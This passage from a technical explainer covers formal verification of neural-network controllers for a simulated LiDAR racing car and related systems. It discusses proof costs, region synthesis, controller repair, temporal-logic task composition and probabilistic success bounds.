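The LiDAR car must enter each segment in an 8-centimetre strip just right of the centre line. In the model, the car's centre can be anywhere across 1.2 metres of the track's width, so the strip is about a fifteenth of the permitted space. The heading may vary by 0.0062 radians in total, or about 0.36 degrees. An unsteered car at the edge of that range, pointing 0.24 degrees to the right, would drift only 2 centimetres sideways over 5 metres.

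The speed in this region is fixed at a single value, the one at which the car stops accelerating. A car that starts from rest approaches that speed but never reaches it, so the region excludes the standing start that the 2019 study allowed.

The 24 centimetres along the track allow for the time between two control updates. The team verified a slightly larger region to allow for the overapproximation in the proofs. They divided it into 1,000 squares per turn, each with sides of 0.5 centimetres. These figures fit a region measuring 10 centimetres across the track (20 squares) and 25 centimetres along it (50 squares). The post-region of each mode is the corresponding box at the end of the segment.

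### The cost of the turns

The team ran the 1,000 computations for each turn on an 80-core machine at 1.2 gigahertz. They also verified an idealised version in which the controller reacts exactly when the car crosses the line, so every segment starts at distance zero. The last column of the table is the number of pieces multiplied by the average hours per piece.

| LiDAR car | Pieces | Branches per piece | Hours per piece | Of which in the networks | Total hours |
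|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 1,000 | 8.22 | 5.80 | 0.31 | 5,800 |
| 90° left | 1,000 | 6.77 | 7.08 | 0.35 | 7,080 |
| 120° right | 1,000 | 12.17 | 12.22 | 0.58 | 12,220 |
| 120° left | 1,000 | 14.62 | 11.41 | 0.53 | 11,410 |
| 90° right, idealised | 20 | 2.30 | 2.18 | 0.11 | 44 |
| 90° left, idealised | 20 | 1.95 | 2.38 | 0.11 | 48 |
| 120° right, idealised | 20 | 3.45 | 2.97 | 0.15 | 59 |
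| 120° left, idealised | 20 | 2.15 | 2.87 | 0.13 | 57 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.35 | 0.93 | 0.043 | 19 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Verifying the four turns took about 36,500 core-hours, which is more than four years on a single core, or 19 days with all 80 cores constantly busy. Verifying the idealised turns took 208 core-hours, 176 times less.

The state-feedback car was much cheaper. Its times are in seconds, and the last column is again arithmetic.

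| State-feedback car | Pieces | Branches per piece | Seconds per piece | Of which in the networks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° right | 24 | 1.50 | 258 | 40 | 1.72 |
| 120° right | 24 | 1.75 | 285 | 38 | 1.90 |
| Straight, first part | 30 | 1.00 | 71 | 17 | 0.59 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.00 | 11 | 3 | 0.003 |

These rows add up to about 4.2 hours. The left turns are missing because they mirror the right turns and need no separate proof. This shortcut doesn't work for the LiDAR car, because its mode predictor may treat left and right differently and its pre-region lies entirely on one side of the centre line. Verifying the two right turns alone took 18,020 hours for the LiDAR car and 3.6 hours for the state-feedback car, a factor of about 5,000.

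### Where the time went

Verifying the LiDAR car with real timing took 176 times as long as verifying the idealised one, mostly because of the 25 centimetres of uncertainty along the track. Covering that range required 50 times as many pieces, and each piece took 3.5 times as long on average because it now had a length as well as a width (50 × 3.5 = 175).

The extra time per piece comes from branching over walls and predicted modes. Dividing the time per piece by the number of branches gives between 0.7 and 1.3 hours in all eight rows for turns. Each branch therefore takes about the same time, and the time per piece varies mainly with the number of branches. Adding uncertainty along the track multiplied the number of branches by about 3.5 in three of the turns and by almost 7 in the 120-degree left turn.

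Sharp turns are the hardest to verify. Their corners enclose more open space, so the rays can reach more combinations of walls. The car also has to steer more strongly, and in that range small changes in the scan produce large changes in the steering angle. Some pieces split into more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours.

The state-feedback car avoids most of this. It has no rays that can hit different walls and no predictor that can be wrong, so it averaged fewer than two branches per piece. The sets also stayed accurate on much larger pieces, 5 by 6 centimetres instead of 0.5 by 0.5, so the team could verify a 30-centimetre-wide strip with only 24 pieces per turn.

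Propagating sets through the neural networks took only 1,771 of the 36,510 hours spent verifying the four LiDAR turns, just under 5%. The rest went into computing the car's motion and the geometry of the rays. Ivanov and colleagues had already identified the model of the rays as the main difficulty in the 2019 study, where the networks took roughly 10% of the time. A network that reacts sharply to its inputs can still add time indirectly, because it enlarges the sets that the tool then has to follow around the corner.

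### Straights of any length

Ivanov and colleagues verified a turn with one time-limited computation. They used induction along the straights because no finite computation can check every permitted length one by one.

Since a simple box of offsets and headings is not invariant, the team looked for a *recurrent set*, which the car may leave as long as it comes back. Let R be this set and let P be the set of offsets, headings and speeds allowed in the post-region, with R inside P. The distance y along the straight plays no part in either set. The proof has two steps:

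1. From every state in the pre-region, the car safely reaches R within the time ℓ_min/v_max, where ℓ_min is the length of the shortest permitted straight and v_max is the top speed.
2. From every state in R, the car returns to R at least some fixed distance ε > 0 further along the track, and it stays in P the whole time.

The time limit in the first step ensures that the car reaches R before the straight can end. After that, the second step applies repeatedly. Each round gains at least ε, so the car can't circle in place or move forward by ever smaller amounts, and it reaches the end of a straight of length L after at most L/ε rounds.

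The car may reach the end of the straight in the middle of a round, when it is outside R. The second step therefore requires the car to stay in P, not merely avoid the walls, so that its offset, heading and speed are within the post-region wherever the straight ends.

Step 2 needs only one starting value of y, because the scan looks the same at every point in a long corridor. The state-feedback car receives its distances to the corners, which change along a straight, so the team capped these distances at 5 metres to get the same effect.

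For the LiDAR car, the first step split the pre-region into 20 pieces and took 19 hours in total, and the second was a single computation that took about two and a half minutes. The pieces only had to divide the pre-region's width, since the car's position along the straight doesn't change the controller's input.

### What the proof certifies

The result certifies that the simulated car drives safely and indefinitely on every track made of the five segments, if it starts in the pre-region.

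The guarantee applies to one set of trained networks and one set of equations. It assumes perfect laser readings, no other vehicle on the track, and a car that follows the equations exactly, without wheel slip or outside disturbance. Changing the track's width, the turn angles or the throttle would change the scans or the motion, so the mode conditions would need new proofs. Covering a car that enters a segment half a degree off course would also require new proofs, although such a car may well be safe.

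The definition of a crash is also lenient. The car counts as safe as long as its centre stays at least 0.15 metres from the walls, as if it were a square with sides of 0.3 metres. But the model's car is 0.45 metres long, and in the 2019 equations its front is 0.225 metres ahead of its centre of mass. A car pointing straight at a wall with its centre 0.16 metres away would count as safe even though its front would already have hit the wall. The 0.3-metre margin in the 2019 study would have excluded such a case. The reported results don't show how close the car came to the walls in the turns.

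### Later work on the same car

By October 2026, no proof of the five-segment benchmark that was faster or covered wider regions had come to light. Later studies instead sped up the tools, added noise or dealt with different driving problems.

The clearest progress is in speed. In *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) replaced Verisig's differential equation for each neuron with a direct polynomial approximation and an error bound. They reported a roughly tenfold improvement in scalability on four test problems, including the single-corner racing car.

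*Verisig 2.0*, by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, reduced the error further. The tool rotates the computed sets to fit them more tightly and absorbs accumulated error into the polynomials before it can grow. On the single-corner benchmark, with a starting range 0.5 centimetres wide, it took 3,654 seconds on one core, 14 times faster than the older Verisig's 52,021. With 40 cores it still took 3,411 seconds, because only the network computation runs in parallel. If the 14-fold speed-up applied to all four turns, the 36,500 hours would fall to about 2,600 by simple division, but the sharper corners and the mode predictor could easily change that figure.

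Two other studies relax the assumption of perfect readings. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) adds uniform random noise to each of the 21 rays as the car drives through a hallway. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses a square track and models the larger faults that occur when a ray glances off metal, making the wall seem to have a gap. Both model the sensor more realistically, but neither covers the five kinds of segment in arbitrary order.

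*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead adds a safety filter, which corrects the controller's actions using a learned measure of how safe each state is. The researchers started the car inside a verified safe set and ran each controller 30 times, for up to 25 seconds. Without the filter, the car crashed in every run, after 36 metres on average. With the filter, it never crashed and covered 187 metres on average, which implies a speed of about 7.5 metres per second, three times that of the 2021 car. These figures come from sampled runs and don't prove that the car is safe on every track.

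Verification over long horizons has also remained slow with the Verisig tools. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) extended Verisig to controllers that choose each action by a short numerical optimisation instead of a trained network. Computing reachable sets for five seconds of motion took 1.2 hours for a simplified drone and 5.4 hours for a cart balancing a pole. The cart's starting positions spanned a tenth of a millimetre and the drone's even less. These times aren't directly comparable with the racing car's because the problems differ, but Le and colleagues name long horizons and large numbers of variables as the main obstacles.

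## Finding the regions and training the controllers in simulation

To prove anything about the racing car, Ivanov and colleagues first needed trained networks and a pre-region and post-region for each of the five modes. Each region is a *box*, which sets a minimum and a maximum for every state variable. Ten boxes in four variables require 80 numbers, and the right values depend on how the networks drive. The team therefore trained the networks first, then used a program to find the regions from simulated drives.

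### The overall procedure

The procedure has three steps:

1. *Learning.* The team chooses rough initial regions and trains controllers to drive the car from each mode's pre-region to its post-region.
2. *Region synthesis.* A program tests the trained controllers in simulation and computes new regions that fit the results.
3. *Verification.* Verisig tries to prove the mode conditions for the new regions.

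A natural initial pre-region contains the mode's permitted starting states, and a natural initial post-region contains all the states in which the mode can end. If no boxes fit the test results, or if the proof fails, the team changes the training reward or the initial regions and starts again. For the racing car, the team retried three or four times with different rewards before the proof succeeded.

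### Learning invariants from implications

The region synthesis builds on a method for finding loop invariants in ordinary programs. Garg, Löding and colleagues, in *ICE* (2014), divided this search between two pieces of software, a learner and a teacher. The learner proposes a set of program states as the invariant without access to the program. The teacher checks the proposal against the program, usually with a constraint solver, and returns one of three kinds of answer if the proposal is wrong:

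- An *example* is a state that the invariant must contain, because the program can enter the loop there.
- A *counterexample* is a state that the invariant must not contain, because the program would leave the loop there and violate the postcondition.
- An *implication* is a pair of states where one pass through the loop leads from the first to the second. If the invariant contains the first state, it must also contain the second.

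Many earlier methods used only examples and counterexamples. Garg and colleagues use a small program to show why this isn't enough. The program reads an array of 100 entries and sets j to 1 when it finds an entry equal to 1. The entry at position p always equals 1, and i counts the entries read so far. A correct invariant is "if i > p, then j = 1".

Suppose that p is 25 and the learner proposes "if i > 50, then j = 1". This may fit every example and counterexample so far, but the loop can lead from i = 50, j = 0, which satisfies the proposal, to i = 51, j = 0, which doesn't. Without implications, the teacher has to guess whether to add the later state or remove the earlier one. Adding the later state would be a mistake, because the remaining entries might not contain a 1, and the loop would then finish with j = 0. With an implication, the teacher doesn't have to guess, and the learner can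 leave out both states.

*Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference* (2019) explains that this is why a standard logic solver can act as the teacher. *LimICE* (2026) extends the framework with a language model and uses the same three kinds of answer.

### Examples from simulated drives

Ivanov and colleagues replaced the constraint solver with a simulator. Each test picks one of the ten regions at random and then a random state inside it. From a state in a pre-region, the simulator runs the full controller until the car reaches the end of the segment or a time limit expires. From a state in a post-region, it picks one of the possible jumps to a next segment. The tests produce two kinds of example:

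- An *unsafe example* is a state at the start of a segment from which the car hits a wall before the segment ends. The pre-region must not contain it.
- An *implication example* is a pair of states x → x′. Either the car starts a segment at x and safely reaches its end at x′, or it ends a segment at x and begins the next one at x′. If the region for x contains x, the region for x′ must contain x′.

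The program also keeps each box between a lower and an upper bound. Every pre-region must contain the permitted starting states of its mode, which guarantees the start condition. Every post-region must lie inside Exit, which guarantees the exit condition.

If a car stalls, it neither crashes nor reaches Exit. The published pseudocode records its last position as a state that the post-region would have to contain. That state lies outside Exit, so the synthesis fails if the pre-region has to contain the car's starting state.

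### The smallest boxes that fit

A set of boxes is *consistent* with the examples if no pre-region contains an unsafe state, every implication holds, and every box stays within its bounds. To find the smallest consistent boxes, the program starts each box at its lower bound. Whenever an implication x → x′ has x inside its box but x′ outside the other box, the program stretches that other box just far enough to include x′. It stops when all implications hold, and it fails if a box contains an unsafe state or exceeds its upper bound.

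An invented example with one variable and one kind of segment shows the steps. The variable is the car's distance from the left wall in metres. The pre-box starts as 0.70 to 0.80 and the post-box as the single point 0.75. Simulation has produced four examples:

- a car that starts at 0.78 ends at 0.83;
- a car that ends at 0.83 starts the next segment at 0.83;
- a car that starts at 0.82 ends at 0.81;
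- a car that starts at 0.95 crashes.

| Pass | Pre-box | Post-box | Violated implication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.75 | start 0.78 → end 0.83 | post-box grows to 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.83 | end 0.83 → start 0.83 | pre-box grows to 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.75 to 0.83 | none | finished |

The drive from 0.82 does not affect the first two passes because 0.82 is still outside the pre-box. In the third pass, 0.82 is inside, but the drive ends at 0.81, which is already in the post-box. The unsafe start at 0.95 stays outside the pre-box in every pass.

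If a car starting at 0.81 also crashed, the synthesis would fail, because the pre-box has to contain 0.80 and 0.83, and any interval containing both also contains 0.81.

The program always stops. Each implication can stretch a box at most once, so with n implications, at most n passes change anything. The resulting boxes are also the smallest possible, because any consistent boxes must contain the lower bounds, so they must also contain the first state the program added, then the next, and so on. Therefore, if the program fails, no consistent boxes exist.

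Unsafe examples can only make this procedure fail; they never reshape a box. Garg and colleagues had noted the same limitation in earlier algorithms that compute smallest sets.

### Why the boxes still need a proof

The computed boxes fit the simulated drives, but nothing is proved about other drives until Verisig has checked the boxes. A failed synthesis is more conclusive than a successful one. Each example is a requirement that any valid regions must meet, so if no boxes inside those bounds meet them all, the controller cannot satisfy the conditions with such boxes, assuming the simulator computes the motion accurately. If the synthesis succeeds, the tests may still have missed a problem. For instance, if one start in a thousand leads outside the post-region, the probability that 1,000 random drives include no such start is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

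Further rounds of testing don't always solve this. Suppose a car starting at x always ends halfway between x and 0.90 and begins the next segment where it ended the last. If the pre-box initially covers 0.70 to 0.80, a drive from 0.80 ends at 0.85, the next at 0.875, and the one after that at 0.8875. The box keeps growing towards 0.90 without reaching it, and at every stage some drives still end outside it, although the box from 0.70 to 0.90 would be correct.

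In ICE theory, a learner *strongly converges* if it finds a correct set in finitely many rounds whenever one exists. Garg and colleagues say that algorithms that compute smallest sets typically lack this property. Ivanov and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance. Slightly widening the final boxes before verification can also help. In the invented example, widening the box to 0.90 would solve the problem.

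### Training one controller for each turn

The team trained the steering networks with TD3, the more stable of the two algorithms used in the 2019 study. Each training drive began at a random state in the pre-region of the turn. At every control step, the car received a reward based on its progress through the turn.

| Phase | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Before the turn | 5 − a·φ² − b·d |
| During the turn | 5 − 3h |
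| After the turn | 5 + 10δ − b·d |
| Crash | −100 |

Here φ is the steering angle, d the distance from the middle of the lane, h the difference between the car's heading and the angle of the turn, and δ the distance covered in that step along the new direction. For the LiDAR car, b is 3 in the 90-degree turn and 0.5 in the 120-degree turn. For the state-feedback car it is 2. The weight a is either 0 or 0.05. (The paper's appendix prints a and b as negative numbers, although its formula already subtracts them. It calls both terms penalties, so the table treats them that way.)

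At top speed, the car covers 0.24 metres per step, so it earns about 7.4 points for each step after the turn. In the 90-degree turn, it loses 0.3 points for each step it is 10 centimetres off the middle. The penalty for a crash equals the basic reward for 20 safe steps.

The penalty on d helps the later proof by drawing the car towards the middle of the track, so the drives end close together and the boxes stay small. A controller trained only to avoid the walls might finish its turns anywhere across the track, and the post-region would have to be just as wide. Ivanov and colleagues found it difficult to train the car to stay in the middle after sharp turns.

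Training each steering network for 200,000 simulated steps took about 15 minutes, and training the mode predictor's networks took a few minutes each. By comparison, the proof for a single turn took thousands of core-hours. The general training procedure trains the predictor on scans from states that the trained controllers visit, since it will encounter those states in use.

### The comparison with single networks

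To test whether dividing the task also helps training, the team trained single networks to drive all of one example track. Each network had two layers of 32, 64 or 128 neurons for the state-feedback car, or 64, 128 or 256 for the LiDAR car. The team trained each size five times, and none of the networks safely completed a lap.

The separate turn controllers, combined with a mode predictor trained beforehand, learned quickly and steadily on the same track. To make the comparison fair, the team added up the training steps of the individual controllers. The paper gives conflicting layer sizes (16 or 32 neurons for the state-feedback car, 64 or 32 for the LiDAR car), but with either size the turn controllers were no larger than the smallest single networks.

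Five runs per network size is a small sample, because a network that succeeds in 45% of training runs would still fail all five about one time in 20. If all three sizes are equally likely to succeed, the 15 runs for one version of the car can be pooled, and a success rate of 18% would give the same chance of failing every run. Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a larger network or a different reward might have worked. They revised the reward for the turn controllers several times but do not report a similar search for the single networks.

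The separate controllers also had other advantages:

- They only had to learn right turns, while the single network had to learn both directions.
- In the LiDAR version, the mode predictor remembers its last prediction, while the single network sees only the current scan. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the single networks also failed with state feedback.
- The reward for a turn depends on whether the car is before, in or after it, and every training drive begins just before the turn it is meant to practise.

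The experiment is good evidence that the full method is easier to train than a single network with the rewards and sizes tried, but it does not show how much each part of the method contributes. A single network trained with mirrored scans and with starts spread along the whole track would be a stronger baseline.

An engineer could use the same network in every mode and still prove the task segment by segment.

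### What people still have to choose

The team chose the five modes by hand, which is easy for a track made of five kinds of segment. It would be harder for a robot tidying a room, where the boundaries between sub-tasks are less clear. The team also had to design the rewards, and changed them until the proof succeeded. A valid proof stays valid however many attempts came before it, unlike a statistical test, which repeated attempts would weaken. But the repeated attempts make it hard to predict how much work a new machine would need.

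#### Shapes other than boxes

A box limits each variable separately, even when the variables are related. A car to the right of the middle is often heading left, and a car to the left is often heading right. A box that contains both states also contains the state where the car is to the right and heading further right. The verifier must prove that the car is safe when it starts in this state, even if this state never occurs at the start of a segment.

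Other learners can describe more complex shapes. Garg and colleagues developed one that searches for the simplest combination of inequalities that fits the examples, and proved that it strongly converges. In *Learning Invariants using Decision Trees and Implication Counterexamples*, Garg, Neider and colleagues adapted decision trees to handle implications. A tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold can describe a union of boxes. In the invented example with a crash at 0.81, a pre-region made of the interval from 0.70 to 0.80 and the point 0.83 would fit all the examples. Each extra piece would give the verifier another starting set to check.

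#### Finding the sub-tasks automatically

*Hierarchical reinforcement learning* studies how a system can divide a long task into reusable skills. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that discover such skills from the system's own experience, from recorded data, or with the help of large pre-trained models such as language models.

Klissarov and colleagues describe benefits including better exploration, easier transfer to new tasks and more interpretable behaviour. They also point out that planning with longer skills takes fewer steps, so model errors have fewer chances to accumulate. The mode method limits the verifier's error in much the same way.

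Discovering the skills takes computation and may need more interaction with the environment. Dividing the task poorly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. For example, a robot with a fixed skill for opening doors may fail to open a stuck door that it needs to push and jiggle, although a controller free to choose each movement could open it.

Dividing a task in a way that helps learning may not help verification. For verification, each mode must also be short enough to keep its reachable sets accurate, and its end states must lie inside the next mode's pre-region. Ivanov and colleagues suggested testing whether hierarchical reinforcement learning produces controllers that are easier to verify, but did not test this.

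### Training with the proof in mind

Engineers can also train a controller to satisfy the property they want to prove. One way is to write the property in *signal temporal logic*, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as an extension of temporal logic to real-valued quantities and time intervals. Each run then gets a *robustness* value, which measures how well it meets the requirement, as well as a true or false result. If a car must always stay at least 0.15 metres from the walls, a run whose closest approach is 0.20 metres has a robustness of 0.05, and a run whose closest approach is 0.10 metres has a robustness of −0.05. A training algorithm can use this number as a reward, but a controller with a high average reward can still fail on rare runs.

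Two methods described earlier also take the proof into account during training. The Vehicle language of Daggitt and colleagues derives a training objective from the property to be verified, and Mandal and co-authors trained the spacecraft's controller together with its certificate.

Another option is to choose a controller that is easy to analyse. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use differentiable weightless controllers, which are trained by gradient descent like ordinary networks but end up as circuits of small lookup tables. Such a controller divides the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and applies one fixed action in each, so a verifier can read off the exact action for a cell instead of bounding a network's output over a range of inputs. Kresse and colleagues report that earlier work found these controllers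 about as good as ordinary networks on demanding control tasks, including a simulated humanoid.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification failed, Ivanov and colleagues retrained the controller. Retraining changes the whole controller, so it can remove one failure and introduce another. Kresse and colleagues developed ReachECO, a program that changes the controller only in selected cells.

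Repairing a failure often requires changing the action in an earlier cell than the one where the failure appears. A car approaching an obstacle at 6 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second squared needs 6²/(2 × 2) = 9 metres to stop. If it is 8 metres away, no action can prevent a crash. Such states form the *losing set*. The repair has to change an action taken while the car still has at least 9 metres.

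ReachECO computes reachable sets forwards, one control step at a time, until an action would lead into the forbidden region or a known part of the losing set. It then works as follows:

1. It searches for other actions that keep the system safe from the failing states. The search must find a safe next action for every cell that the system may reach.
2. If it finds none, it goes back one step and searches for a safe plan that is one step longer.
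3. Once it has plans for all failures, a constraint solver looks for a single controller that follows at least one plan for each. This is necessary because two plans may require different actions in the same cell. Among the possible controllers, the solver prefers those close to the original.
4. ReachECO resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the repair affects.

Any repaired controller that ReachECO returns is safe for the whole checked horizon, and safe forever if the reachable sets stop growing. Kresse and colleagues also proved that ReachECO always stops, and that with an exhaustive search it finds a repair whenever one exists within its cells, actions and overapproximations. A failed search therefore does not prove that the real system cannot be controlled safely.

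#### Results

The main test was the adaptive cruise control problem that Teuber and co-authors had used. The starting states covered about 96% of the states in which the cars approach each other and full braking could still prevent a collision. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and proved each one safe for unlimited time. Their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The table compares ReachECO with other methods, some of which received the exact losing set in advance.

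| Method | Losing set given | Proved safe | Time | Actions changed | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning of the circuit controllers | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning of ordinary networks | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% | 0.036 |
| Added patch network (REASSURE) | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only new action | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% | 0.057 |
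| Fine-tuning with temporal logic (STLGym) | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% | 0.151 |

REASSURE changed the least, partly because its ordinary network was safer to begin with. The available verifier could not analyse the patched network, so nobody knows whether the patch was sufficient. STLGym fine-tuned the controllers for 200,000 more steps, but none was safe in every test run, and in some runs the reward fell considerably. The times for these two methods do not include a proof of the result.

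In another test, a simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 sampled runs, but the reachable sets indicated a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and certified the car in 42 seconds. The sampled runs almost never visited several of the changed regions. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the runs had missed a rare failure or the overapproximation had produced a false alarm. ReachECO also certified three spacecraft docking controllers. It changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total, for the controller with the most unsafe behaviour in simulation.

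#### Limits for a car with a laser scanner

Long plans take a long time to search. With a smaller set of starting states in the cruise control test, ReachECO could choose among 11 actions at each step. The full set required plans of at least 11 steps, for which 11 choices per step would give about 285 billion sequences, so the researchers allowed only full braking as a new action. Knowing the losing set makes the search much faster. On the smaller starting set, the average time was 163 seconds with no knowledge of the losing set, 29 seconds when the program learned parts of it as it went, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set.

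ReachECO's controllers also take the system's state as input, while the racing car's networks take 21 laser distances. Dividing each distance into ten ranges would create 10²¹ cells, although many would match scans that never occur. ReachECO's definition of safety doesn't require the system to reach its goal, so an engineer using ReachECO for a mode condition would still need to prove that the car arrives in the post-region. One way is to treat late arrival as a violation, as the racing car study did.

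## Task graphs and guarantees that hold with a stated probability

The proof for the racing car had to cover every order of segments because the car cannot choose which segment comes next. A delivery drone that must visit two depots can choose which to visit first, so it needs a proof for only one order. The choice matters because a controller may be provably safe from one depot but not from the other.

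### Searching for an order with a proof

*Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives* (Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros, 2022) starts with a collection of trained networks, each meant to fly a drone to one region, and looks for a sequence of them that provably completes a task from every state in a given starting set. The task is a temporal-logic formula, which can use "until" as well as "eventually". "Avoid region 2 until region 1" means that the drone stays out of region 2 at least until it has entered region 1. The method accepts only *co-safe* tasks, which a finite run can complete, so it doesn't cover the racing car's endless drive.

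Existing software turns the formula into a finite automaton that records progress. For "visit region 2, but not before region 1", the automaton needs three states: nothing visited yet, region 1 visited, and task complete. Each arrow from one state to another is a *reach-avoid* problem, in which the drone has to enter a target region and avoid certain other regions on the way. The search then works as follows:

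1. It begins at the automaton's initial state, with the given starting set.
2. It picks an arrow and a network trained for that arrow's target region, and computes an overapproximated reachable set for each time step.
3. If all the sets before step H avoid the forbidden regions and the set at step H lies entirely inside the target, the arrow is safe. The set at step H becomes the starting set for the next arrow.
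4. If no network works for the arrow, the search backtracks and tries another.

A successful search produces a timetable, such as "network 1 for three steps, then network 2 for two". The drone switches networks by counting steps, so it needs no mode predictor.

Because each flight starts from the computed arrival set of the one before, nobody has to choose pre-regions and post-regions in advance. But the error from each flight carries over into the next instead of resetting at the switch. Visiting regions in a different order also leads to different arrival sets, so the algorithm makes a separate copy of an automaton state for each way of reaching it. If the drone may visit five regions in any order, there are 5! = 120 orders to consider, although the search stops at the first order that works.

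Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. They trained networks with two layers of 30 neurons to imitate a controller that plans ahead by numerical optimisation. Each network learned from 16,000 examples, except where the table gives a different number.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Visit regions 1 and 2 in either order and avoid two obstacles | Proved: region 2 after three steps, then region 1 after three more |
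| Visit region 1 or region 2 and avoid two obstacles | No proof with a network for region 1 trained on only 100 examples; proved with the network for region 2, in six steps |
| Visit region 1, then region 2 | No strategy found |

In the last task, one of the computed sets on the way to region 1 lay entirely inside region 2. The true states are always within the computed set, so the violation was real. This doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the search skips some options. For example, it never runs a network for a few steps just to reach a better starting position. It also keeps the first network that works for an arrow, even if another would leave the drone better placed for the next flight. Wang and colleagues accept these gaps because a fuller search would take longer.

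The model moves in discrete steps, so the proofs don't cover the drone's path between steps. This could matter because there are only three steps per region.

### Reachable sets computed from samples

*Verified Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems with Temporal Logic Tasks* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) extends the search to machines with random disturbances and unknown equations of motion. The method needs only a simulator and an upper limit on the disturbance.

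To compute the next reachable set, the method draws M states at random from the current one and simulates a single step from each. It then takes the *convex hull* of the resulting states, the smallest region without dents that contains them all, and widens it by a margin ε. The widened set contains every reachable state with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ depends on M, ε and the number of state variables. For a plan of F steps, all the sets are correct with probability at least (1 − δ)^F.

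In simulation, a wheeled robot had to visit two regions in either order and avoid two obstacles. With 600,000 samples and a margin of 0.03, each set was correct with probability at least 0.9996. The search found a 33-step plan that reaches one region in 7 steps and the other in 26 more, so the guarantee for the whole plan holds with probability at least 0.9996³³ ≈ 0.9869. For a 43-step plan on a different task, this bound was 0.9829.

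The 0.9869 is the probability that the sampling produced correct sets, so it does not imply that about 13 runs in a thousand will fail. If the sets are correct, the robot completes the task on every run, for any disturbance within the limit. The analysis does not cover how often the robot fails when the sets are incorrect.

Using fewer samples saves time but requires a wider margin. With 50,000 samples, computing the sets took 12 seconds instead of 66, but the margin had to grow to 0.1. The sets for the second leg then overlapped the obstacles, and the proof failed.

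### How failure probabilities accumulate

Some machines can't complete a task every time. If a robot's wheels slip at random, an unlucky series of slips may make it fail whatever its controller does. The most an engineer can then prove is that the robot succeeds with at least a stated probability.

Suppose each sub-task, from every permitted start, has probability at least p of succeeding and ending in a permitted start for the next sub-task. Then two sub-tasks in a row both succeed with probability at least p². This holds even if their outcomes are not independent, because wherever the first sub-task ends when it succeeds, the second still succeeds with probability at least p. By the same reasoning, k sub-tasks in a row all succeed with probability at least pᵏ.

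With p = 0.99 and 50 sub-tasks, the guaranteed probability of success is only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. The true probability may be higher, but the bound can't be improved without more information, because it is exact when every start succeeds with probability 0.99. To guarantee 0.95 over the whole sequence, each sub-task would have to succeed with a probability of about 0.99897, which lowers its permitted failure rate from one in a hundred to about one in a thousand.

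For any p below 1, pᵏ approaches zero as k grows, so a bound of this kind guarantees nothing about an endless drive.

### Planning with minimum success probabilities

Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use an optimisation program to set how reliable each sub-task has to be. Their example is a labyrinth of rooms, some of which contain lava. A robot must travel from one corner to another without touching the lava, with a success probability of at least 0.95.

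Each sub-task crosses one room. Its *entry conditions*, *exit conditions* and time limit are fixed in advance, but the robot still has to learn the controller. From every entry state, the controller for sub-task c must reach an exit state within the time limit with probability at least p_c. Entry and exit conditions play the same role as pre-regions and post-regions. Each sub-task's exit set must either lie entirely inside another's entry set or not overlap it, so the choice of next sub-task doesn't depend on exactly where the last one ended.

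The labyrinth then reduces to a small graph. At each point, a planner chooses a sub-task c to run. With probability p_c the run moves on to the next point, and with probability 1 − p_c it ends in failure. Neary and colleagues proved that if every sub-task meets its requirement, the real system reaches the goal with at least the probability calculated from the graph. The proof applies the product argument above to each route and adds up the results.

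#### Assigning the probabilities

The program looks for the smallest values of p_c that still allow a good enough plan. Let x(s, c) be the expected number of times that the robot runs sub-task c at point s, and let 1 − δ be the required success probability, here 0.95. The program minimises the sum of all p_c, subject to

- for every point s other than goal and failure: Σ x(s, c) = start(s) + Σ x(s′, c′)·p_c′,
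- for the goal: Σ x(s′, c′)·p_c′ ≥ 1 − δ.

The sums containing s′ and c′ run over all sub-tasks that lead to point s, and start(s) is 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. The equation requires the robot to leave each point as often as it arrives there. The inequality sets the minimum probability of reaching the goal. The products of x and p make the problem harder to solve than an ordinary linear program, but the solver Gurobi finds the best solution for graphs of this size.

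A sub-task that isn't part of the plan gets p_c = 0, so the robot spends no time learning it.

#### Revising them

After each round of training, the robot tests the newly trained controller in 300 runs. The observed success rate becomes a lower limit on the required success rate p_c, since there is no reason to require less than the controller already achieves. If the sub-task has used up its training budget, the observed rate also becomes an upper limit. The program then finds values of p_c that minimise the remaining gap between requirement and performance, and the robot next trains on the sub-task with the largest gap. The procedure ends when a plan meets the overall requirement or when no values of p_c can meet it.

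#### What happened in the labyrinth

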